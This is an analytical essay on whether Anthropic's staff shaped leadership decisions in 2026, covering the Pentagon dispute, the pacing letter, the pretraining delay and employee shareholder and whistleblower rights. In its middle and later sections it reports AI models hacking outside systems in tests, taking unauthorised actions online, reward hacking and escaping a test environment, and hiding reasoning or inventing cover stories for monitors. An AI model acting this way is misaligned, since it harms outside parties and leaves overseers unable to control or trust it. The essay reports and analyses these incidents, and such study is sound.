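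The department threatened either to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it needs, or to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was indispensable and the second that it was a hazard. Anthropic still refused, and the deadline set by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, passed on Friday 27 February. Donald Trump told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products over six months. Hegseth then announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, in terms so broad that Mowshowitz thought they could have destroyed it. OpenAI signed its own contract with the department that evening.

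The formal designation in March was narrower and mainly affected work on government contracts. Mowshowitz, who sided with Anthropic and considered the designation illegal, thought the company could survive it. By May the government was reportedly negotiating a new contract for classified use of Claude. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the contract would not include an "all lawful use" clause and would forbid using the model on Americans' data. Anthropic had lost less than it feared and might get much of what it wanted. But its leaders did not know that in February, so the refusal is strong evidence that they would take a serious risk for a principle.

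If engineers supported the refusal, Amodei could lose a government customer without also worrying about losing engineers. Their support may also have made it harder for him to back down. After the Project Maven protest at Google, Anthropic's leaders could easily imagine their own engineers objecting if asked to help spy on Americans.

Both explanations are plausible, but there is hardly any evidence for either. No letter from Anthropic's staff to its leadership about the dispute seems to have become public, and no employee is known to have threatened to resign if Amodei gave way. Employees who already expected him to refuse would have had no reason to write such a letter. There is also no report that he was close to accepting the Pentagon's terms and changed his mind after hearing from employees.

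Amodei had firm opinions about what states might do with AI before Anthropic had any staff, so his concern did not originate with its engineers. The Decoder summarises an early quarrel at OpenAI about whether it might one day sell artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, to governments or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, could accept the idea, but Amodei found it completely unacceptable. Amodei was later willing to sell a chatbot to the US military, though that is a much smaller step.

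Staff therefore more likely agreed with a position he had already settled on than forced him to hold it. They may still have made it harder for him to retreat, but that would have changed the outcome only if he had been tempted to. Dated drafts of the contract could show whether he was. If, for example, Anthropic offered to drop one of its limits on the Wednesday and withdrew the offer after a staff meeting on the Thursday, its employees would deserve much of the credit for the refusal.

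The clearest effect of Anthropic's internal culture on the dispute was to make it harder to settle. On the Friday evening, soon after OpenAI signed its contract, Amodei wrote to his staff on Slack. Someone leaked the message the following Wednesday, just as talks with the Pentagon were resuming. Mowshowitz, in *AI #158*, thought one paragraph "came out spectacularly badly" and blamed the leak for a new crisis. This was probably the message in which, according to The Decoder, Amodei called Altman "mendacious" and accused him of "a pattern of behavior". Amodei's frankness with employees helps him keep their trust, but here it led to a setback that probably few of them wanted.

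### Amodei's list and Calvin's

Amodei gave his fullest public defence of such decisions in October 2026, after Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal AI safety bill. The draft would have let a court halt a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic's policy team of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He also quoted Charlie Bullock, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker in some important ways than one already before Congress.

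On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, complained that Anthropic was still not addressing the central criticism. He listed nine of the company's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its talk of caution. Two days later Amodei replied on X with a list of nine decisions from the past year that he said had improved safety at a commercial cost. The table groups both lists by subject and is based on *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

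| Subject | Amodei's list | Calvin's list |
|---|---|---|
| Law and policy | Support for California's safety law, SB 53; the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*; support for export controls | The draft federal bill |
| Safeguards | Strict biological filters; the Mythos delay | Dropping the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models |
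| Business | The Pentagon dispute; refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies; giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A team designing its own chips; $500 billion in computing deals |
| AI research | None | Heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks |
| Public statements | Detailed reports on models and risks | A letter to Congress playing down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the comment that "you can't do safety from second place" |

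Amodei called the chips, the computing deals and the two items on AI research ordinary business. They are ordinary for a company that wants to lead, but Calvin was questioning whether a company that fears AI should be trying so hard to lead. Amodei defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policies as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the letter, the comment and the draft bill, and conceded that the company could have handled them better.

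Amodei thought his own list far outweighed Calvin's, but there is no obvious common measure for comparing items such as strict biological filters and $500 billion in computing deals. Most of Amodei's examples made particular products safer, made the company more open or supported regulation, and none slowed its research. Calvin's include several that speed research up. Someone who mainly fears misuse of today's models will find Amodei's list reassuring, while someone who fears a runaway race to build more powerful ones will probably give more weight to Calvin's.

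Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks that other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of them. Some of the decisions may also have helped Anthropic's business over the following years, despite their initial cost. Many people in AI safety took the decision to withhold Claude in 2022 as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, and Anthropic recruits from that community. Co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money".

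Even if every item on Amodei's list was a pure sacrifice, the list would be strong evidence against the view that leaders care only about profit, but it would not show whether staff had constrained them. Leaders who fear AI would make such sacrifices without being pushed, though pressure from frightened engineers might also lead to the same decisions. In Mowshowitz's summary of the lists, neither man credits or blames the staff for anything.

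Biological filtering is the item on Amodei's list with the best evidence of staff influence. Constantin reports Amodei saying that biologists joke about how strict the filters are, and that rivals sometimes use this against Anthropic when selling to customers. Holden Karnofsky describes colleagues defending this costly safeguard against proposals from others inside the company to weaken it, but he gives no dates and does not say whether any of the proposals came from leadership.

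### Two retreats in October

There is no dated staff objection to something leadership wanted to do in any of the release decisions or in the refusal to the Pentagon. The 2022 Slack discussion comes closest, but it has no exact date, and no leader is known to have taken the opposing side. Calvin's list includes two better candidates, because in both cases Anthropic took a position and then partly gave it up.

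In one case, Anthropic backed away from its letter to Congress, which had described the hacking incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, rather than as evidence that Claude had bad goals. Its alignment researchers were well placed to object, since they study whether models have such goals, and a letter dismissing the possibility would have embarrassed them. But people outside the company could object too, and it is not known who persuaded leadership to change its position.

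The other was the draft bill. Mowshowitz wanted to publicise it quickly, partly so that Anthropic's employees could "look into this and ask questions". Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, promised to revise the section on state laws so that states would keep a larger role. He defended much of the rest. He explained this publicly in reply to outside critics and did not mention complaints from colleagues. If employees questioned the bill on Slack that weekend, before Cimino made his promise, their messages would be some of the best evidence yet that staff can change what leadership does.

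## Staff calls for a slowdown and the delayed training run

Between July and December 2026, Anthropic's employees pressed for caution more openly than in any earlier dispute. Hundreds signed an open letter, one resigned with a public warning, and others spoke to reporters. In the same months, leadership paused some training, called on the industry to slow down, and postponed work on the company's next frontier model.

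| Date in 2026 | Employees | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 500 sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Dario Amodei and two other co-founders sign it, and the company endorses it |
| 31 August | | Anthropic discloses that it paused some training and testing |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns, and colleagues approve in a group chat | |
| 12 September | | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
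| 26 October | | The prospectus mentions a delayed training run |
| 24 November | Axios reports employees' doubts about unreleased models | A spokesperson points to the delay |
| 30 November | | Amodei's second essay gives the length of the delay |

In this order, leadership appears to be answering its staff. But some of its decisions had causes that were older than the complaints.

### The letter that Amodei signed

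"Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research needed to develop the next ones. Fortune (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now.

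The pseudonymous akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the letter appeared. It has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Between a tenth and just over a quarter of Anthropic's staff signed on the first day, depending on how much the company had grown by July. Notebookcheck reports that the total had reached 1,293 by 30 July.

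The letter was hardly a protest against leadership, since Anthropic's chief executive signed it alongside staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, lists Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories and says that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

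Axios also reports that the signatories accepted that no single laboratory could realistically slow down alone, which gave leadership a ready answer to anyone who wanted Anthropic to do so. Mowshowitz, however, was encouraged in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that such a letter could attract so much support. Worried employees could now see how many colleagues agreed with them, which might make it easier to raise the subject at work.

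### The summer pauses

On 30 July, two days after the letter, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but an outside company's misconfigured test environment left the connection open. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test. In all these tests, the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking.

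Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company had responded by pausing outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it had also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

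Anthropic had a technical reason to worry about reinforcement learning. Some practice tasks have flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating, and a model that learns to cheat on them may behave badly elsewhere. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' computers and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations.

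Some people in the industry credited the open letter for the pauses. Nolan quotes Roon, the OpenAI employee who called Anthropic a cult, asking, "Pacing the frontier success story?" A later Fortune article says the companies acted "partly in response", but it's unclear whether this refers to the letter or to rising concern in general. Leadership did change its position. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause for safety reasons as long as it followed its own safeguards.

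The incidents explain the change better than the open letter does. Representative Casar's office notes in a letter to the company that Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure and five days before the open letter appeared. Employees at Google and Meta also signed the open letter, but by 2 September only Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies whose models had attacked outsiders, had disclosed a pause. The comparison is imperfect because far fewer people signed at Google and Meta. Still, three break-ins seem reason enough for Anthropic to stop and check its tests without a letter.

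Anthropic had taken similar steps before. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month after finding that it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning. The company says its security team directed this effort, which took priority over research where necessary. If so, one group of employees could interrupt the work of others, at least with leadership's support. There is no sign that leadership had to be persuaded.

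Employees were not always careful. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers may have feared AI as much as anyone at the company and still rushed to clear a backlog.

### Coxon and the group chat

When Jacob Coxon resigned in early September, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Leadership could hardly endorse that accusation the way it could endorse a letter to Washington.

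The New York Times report *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, by Isaac and Conger, quotes messages from a group chat among Anthropic workers. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and that this was good.

These messages are better evidence than most of what outsiders have about opinion inside Anthropic, because employees wrote them for each other, not for a reporter. They show that Coxon's fears were familiar to at least some colleagues before he left. But the report quotes only two people, and members of a group chat may have chosen each other because they agree. The messages also don't show that anyone in the chat had taken the complaint to Amodei.

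Six people told Isaac and Conger that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Isaac and Conger's report covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, but they do not say where these workers were employed. If any were at Anthropic, its leaders received a direct request to pause shortly before they postponed a training run.

Executives had reasons to refuse such a request even if they sympathised with it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares, and Chinese companies had competitive models. Two people told the newspaper that the companies also feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed to pause together. A company that paused alone would avoid that problem but risk falling behind.

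### The essay of 12 September

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on the Saturday of the week Coxon resigned, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of models." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives two recent developments as the reasons his position had hardened, and neither involves pressure from his staff. AI was beginning to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

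He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with permanent access similar to an employee's, who would check whether a company followed its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026).

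Amodei would probably have published an essay of this kind even if Coxon had not resigned. On 31 August, before the resignation, Anthropic had mentioned the employees' letter and promised to "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute to coordinated pacing. The letter is more likely than the resignation to have prompted the essay, though Amodei had signed the letter himself. The timing does make the essay look like an answer to Coxon, who may have hurried Amodei or made him write more strongly.

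The resignation may also have helped Amodei. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expected people to receive the essay well because others, including Coxon, had made safety a mainstream concern. If Amodei already wanted to call for a slowdown, a frightened former employee influenced him by making that easier, but did not constrain him.

Embedded evaluators resemble the independent safeguards that Joe Benton called for in the same month. They could also make employees more effective by giving an engineer with a concern someone to tell outside the chain of command. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

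Anthropic invited the non-profit METR to examine internal data and interview staff. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Until evaluators can see and publish more, employees will remain best able to tell whether the company keeps its promises.

### When leadership decided on the delay

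Most people learned of the delayed training run from Amodei's essay of 30 November, but leadership had made the decision more than a month earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points to Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. In its section on risks to investors, the company disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft.

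Mills's Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The training run's delay had been public for four weeks by then, so neither this article nor the open letter that Shaya Zarkesh published on 1 December can have caused it. But the debates Mills describes may have started earlier.

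More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything the public could use and very hard to contain in tests. Some models also appeared to hide their reasoning or make up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees of frontier companies said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

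The article does not separate Anthropic's employees from OpenAI's, so it doesn't establish how many people at Anthropic wanted to stop. In July, employees and executives could sign the same letter because it was only a request for tools. The article does show that by November some insiders wanted to use the strongest tool, a halt to training, and Amodei did not.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned the pretraining delay. The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

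### What Amodei announced on 30 November

In the second essay Amodei described the delay in more detail, along with several other measures:

- Anthropic will begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.
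- In recent months the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, which is the running of finished models. It is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).
- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. This is an experiment. During the wait, models that Anthropic has judged safe for internal use can still help with safety and security research.
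- Anthropic is holding back new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker describes this as a hold on new frontier releases, while Tech Trenches says it applies to some newer models.
- The company has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for the training and running of its most sensitive models. Its Responsible Scaling Officer also signs off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run.

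According to the Russian magazine Profile, Amodei wrote in a note to the essay that smaller-scale work on the next model was continuing despite the delay. He wrote that this work would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The wait is meant to keep people involved by giving researchers time to find out what is wrong with a new model before its flaws affect the next one. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum he proposed.

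### Whether staff caused the delay

There is more reason to suspect staff influence here than in the Gulf investment or the decision to refuse the Pentagon, because leadership planned to start pretraining in November and then chose not to. It made that choice at most a few months after hundreds of employees signed the letter, and probably within weeks of Coxon's resignation. If some of the workers who asked executives to pause until safeguards were ready were from Anthropic, they got something similar, though much shorter than many of them probably wanted.

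*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He wrote that Anthropic had acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If that is accurate, something other than an incident changed leadership's mind, and pressure from staff is one possibility.

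But by his explanation, the delay could have happened without any pressure from staff. He wrote that "we" had recently decided to demand a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. The employees who work on alignment and security most likely told leadership that the existing standard was too low. They would have constrained leadership only if it had wanted to start the training run in November anyway and they had refused.

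Amodei does not mention employees' objections in that passage. Elsewhere in the essay he repeats his story about new hires who tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, but that story is about influence on his competitors' executives. His silence about his own staff proves little, because few chief executives would say publicly that their engineers had forced them to delay a product.

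The prospectus and the essay also give slightly different reasons. In October Anthropic told investors about the threat of theft. In November Amodei gave equal prominence to alignment, which worries many of his employees most. He may have chosen each emphasis to suit his readers, or a security project may have grown to include alignment because staff asked for it. Internal versions of the plan from September and October could show which explanation is right.

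Several other explanations for the delay have nothing to do with staff. Anthropic had been worried about well-resourced thieves since at least April, when it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The summer's break-ins had made the danger more obvious, even if no incident led directly to the delay. Anthropic also admitted that its tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", which gave it a good reason to improve them before training a more powerful model.

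A commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount that autumn. So Anthropic could wait six weeks without necessarily losing ground to its main rival. It still risked losing ground to Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Anthropic also had political and financial reasons to slow down. Members of Congress were questioning it about the break-ins, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. A company that asks for a legal limit on the pace of AI development is more convincing if it has slowed down first. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it may have feared that a stolen or badly behaved model would ruin the sale. The sale does not explain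 why Amodei gave the details only afterwards, but by then he had another reason to publicise them, because he wanted Congress to act.

Critics suggested less flattering explanations for the delay. One person quoted by Freedom Bunker thought Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as moral restraint. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and needed the computing power for later stages of training, which would make the gap a normal part of the cycle. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date.

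The evidence suggests that leaders and many employees both wanted the delay, mainly because of weak security and frightening events that summer. Staff pressure may have made the delay come sooner or last longer. A strong claim that staff constrained leadership would need evidence that leaders resisted the delay, and no public record shows that they did.

Staff are more likely to have influenced the hold on releases. Mills reported on 24 November that employees were debating whether to release future frontier models at all, and six days later Amodei announced that some would have to wait. Even so, Amodei was concerned that users might misuse the models, while the employees Mills describes were afraid that nobody could control them. Better misuse filters would remove his reason for the hold but not theirs.

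### What employees asked for and what they got

Employees were never a single group with a single list of demands. The table sets the main requests beside Anthropic's nearest response.

| Request | Response | What employees did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Tools to pace automated AI research (the July letter) | Support for the letter, a 14-day wait and a proposal for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days | A law, or limits that bind other companies |
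| A pause until there are proper safeguards (workers at unnamed companies, September) | Pretraining delayed until January, or later if safety work falls short | A pause in other work, or an outside judge of when safeguards are ready |
| No public release of models that cannot be released safely (employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, November) | New frontier models held back until Anthropic can detect misuse better | A limit on using those models inside the company, beyond the 14 days |
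| An end to training new models (some insiders, November) | None | The whole request |

Leadership generally went furthest towards requests that it had already supported in public, such as government tools for pacing. It granted a limited pause and rejected a complete stop. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The employees who want to stop now may think it has already reached that point.

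Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, with Mythos limited to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research, told CNBC. Amodei had said from the beginning that pacing did not mean halting progress.

The transfer of researchers may be the most important concession. A training run can catch up after a six-week delay, but a team that loses some of its best people to safety work will probably be slower for as long as they are away. Dozens of people plus another 100 is a small fraction of the workforce, but it could be a large fraction of those who know how to train a frontier model. When Anthropic moved people in April, however, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early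 summer. If the new transfers are equally short, they will slow the teams only briefly.

### Whether six weeks is enough

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay was a real sacrifice because it used up nearly half of that lead.

The delay looks much smaller when measured as time for safety research. In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. The six-week delay is about an eighth of one year. Anthropic has also sped up, with METR estimating in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

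If Anthropic did no work for six weeks and then worked at double its old speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks, 77% more than in a full year at the old speed. This example exaggerates how much the delay slows progress, since smaller-scale work continues. An employee who was frightened by the pace of progress in 2025 would therefore find it much faster in 2027, even with the delay.

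Tech Trenches similarly complains that Amodei mentioned the cost of the four-month hold on Mythos only much later, but was now using a delay less than half as long to promote a programme of legislation. However, Anthropic could still use Mythos during the hold, whereas postponing pretraining delays the next model for everyone, including Anthropic.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, said of the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The autumn delay has the same weakness, because Anthropic chose the original date, the new date and the standard it has to meet, and will decide in January whether it has met that standard. Mowshowitz objects to the wider strategy. He thinks what Anthropic treats as the highest standard of safety is still far too low, so a race to reach it does not justify a race to superintelligence.

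Defenders reply that Anthropic could not do much more alone. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a person who puts the chance of a good outcome at about 80% if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and perhaps 60% if a competitor does. By those estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, because the competitor would carry on. The argument is sound if the two figures are right. But an employee who accepts it would let leadership continue at almost any level of risk, as long as other companies seemed worse.

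Another commenter thought someone at Anthropic would blow the whistle if the company used the delay as cover for racing ahead. This may be the episode's best argument for staff influence. Outsiders cannot see when a training run starts, but the people who run the computing clusters and the researchers who were told that security was not good enough in November can. Amodei promised them a higher standard, so he would find it awkward to start in January without meeting it. The employees would recognize a weak explanation, but they could still accept it, as critics say they have before.

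## Employees' formal powers and financial stakes

If leadership starts the next training run in January without meeting the standard Dario Amodei promised, engineers who know this can complain on Slack or resign. They also have the right, regardless of his goodwill, to vote as shareholders, report breaches of company policy and, in some circumstances, go to the authorities without losing their jobs. But many of them now own valuable stock, which may make them less willing to use these rights.

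### Who votes on what

Anthropic set out five classes of stock in its prospectus of 26 October 2026.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
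| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, the share follows the split of the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can settle any ordinary issue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Amodei therefore needs the support of only three other founders, all people he has worked with for years, to outvote the shareholders.

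Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic resume giving its complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the founders' 50.1%. Employees cast 10% of the Class A votes, all in favour, and the other 90% split 45% for and 55% against. The proposal therefore wins 10% + (90% × 0.45) = 50.5% of the Class A vote.

If four founders oppose the proposal, it fails with about 25% of the total vote. Even a unanimous Class A vote would bring it to only 49.9%. But if three founders support it, three oppose it and one abstains, the Class F share splits in the same proportions as Class A, and the proposal passes with 50.5%. Without the employees' votes, it would get only 45%.

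Employees could therefore decide a general vote only if the founders were deadlocked and other investors were closely divided. Even then, the board could probably ignore the result, because shareholder proposals about how to run a company are usually advisory. Shareholders also don't normally vote on the kinds of decisions that have divided opinion at Anthropic, such as whether to accept the Pentagon's terms or when to train a model.

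### The employees' own class of stock

Class E stock gives employees a vote of their own, but what they can do with it is much less clear. Anthropic mentions only "certain limited matters" on the cover of the prospectus. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information, which described the stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Neither description specifies the issues or the majority employees would need.

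Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is plausible, because when Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The news site Libnanews reports that under the final prospectus, the conditions for amending the Class T share are still separate from those for ordinary votes. Employees' votes could well count towards meeting the Class T conditions, but that depends on their exact wording, and Mowshowitz's summary doesn't say what majority is required.

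If changing the Trust requires a majority of Class E votes as well as the founders' share, employees can veto an attempt by the founders to weaken it. If the founders' and employees' votes are counted together, the founders might need only a small minority of employees, and the rest could not stop them. On Mowshowitz's reading, employees would need the founders' support to change the Trust in either case. The power to change the Trust would also be a strange one to rely on for caution, because employees would be using it to help the founders defeat a body that is supposed to restrain the company.

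Employees would not all have an equal say, either. Mowshowitz writes that Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the number of shares an employee has pledged to charity. An early researcher who had pledged 500,000 shares would have roughly a thousand times as many votes as a recent hire who had pledged 500. Early employees received their stock when it was cheap, so they probably have the most votes. They are likely to be more worried about AI than newer colleagues, but leadership has had more time to persuade them.

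Class E stock expires when the founders' Class F share does. The Class F share begins to expire if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and Libnanews reports that the company takes it back 450 days after that. Employees would then lose their special vote and have only their ordinary Class A votes, while the Trust would keep its power over the board. This would happen as new leaders, perhaps less worried about AI, were replacing the founders.

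### Appealing to the Trust

Employees do not choose the trustees, who select their own successors. Lichtenberg lists four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

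The trustees see employees' comments on Risk Reports. If they agreed with an engineer that a model was too dangerous, they would have to either persuade the directors to act or replace some of them. The directors would then have to overrule Amodei or dismiss him. This might work in a long dispute about how he runs the company, but it is too slow to stop a release planned for next week. The trustees are not known to have removed a director over a staff complaint.

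### Reporting a breach

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if it concerned that officer's conduct. Anthropic promised to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to keep the board informed of substantial cases.

The channel's usefulness depends on what the policy requires. An employee can report that a Risk Report left out a bad test result, but releasing a dangerous model may not breach the policy now that the promise to pause is gone. No anonymous report or its outcome seems to be public.

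California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of that law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

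However, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether Claude can help build a biological weapon probably qualifies, while an engineer who makes pretraining faster may not. The law therefore gives the least help to the capabilities staff who were supposed to succeed where a safety team would not. They can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be illegal, but much of what Anthropic's staff fear is legal. Neither law protects an employee for just taking her fears to a newspaper. No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53 against Anthropic.

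Former employees have more freedom to speak than they once did. After a dispute in 2024 over Anthropic's severance agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would not enforce old non-disparagement terms against anyone raising safety concerns. That October, Anthropic promised in its scaling policy not to impose terms that would discourage people from raising such concerns publicly. Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh have both criticised the company since leaving, apparently without legal trouble. But leadership can rewrite the policy, and former employees may still be unable to reveal confidential test results that would prove their criticisms right.

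### Rights that came with the flotation

Anthropic's employees gained some legal protection when the company listed its shares. Federal law bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic has told investors that it delayed a training run for security reasons. An engineer who had good reason to believe this was false could report it as possible fraud with that protection, even if the decision to train the model was legal.

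The flotation also made it much easier for employees to sue. Shareholders can ask a Delaware court to enforce Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation. In an unlisted company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's May valuation would have cost about $19 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. At the flotation price of $83 a share, that is 24,097 shares, which one early employee or a few newer ones together could own.

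Employees who sued Anthropic's directors would probably lose. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. But if the case survived early attempts to dismiss it, it could force Anthropic to produce the dated drafts and sworn testimony that outsiders need to judge whether staff influence its decisions.

### What employees own and when they can sell it

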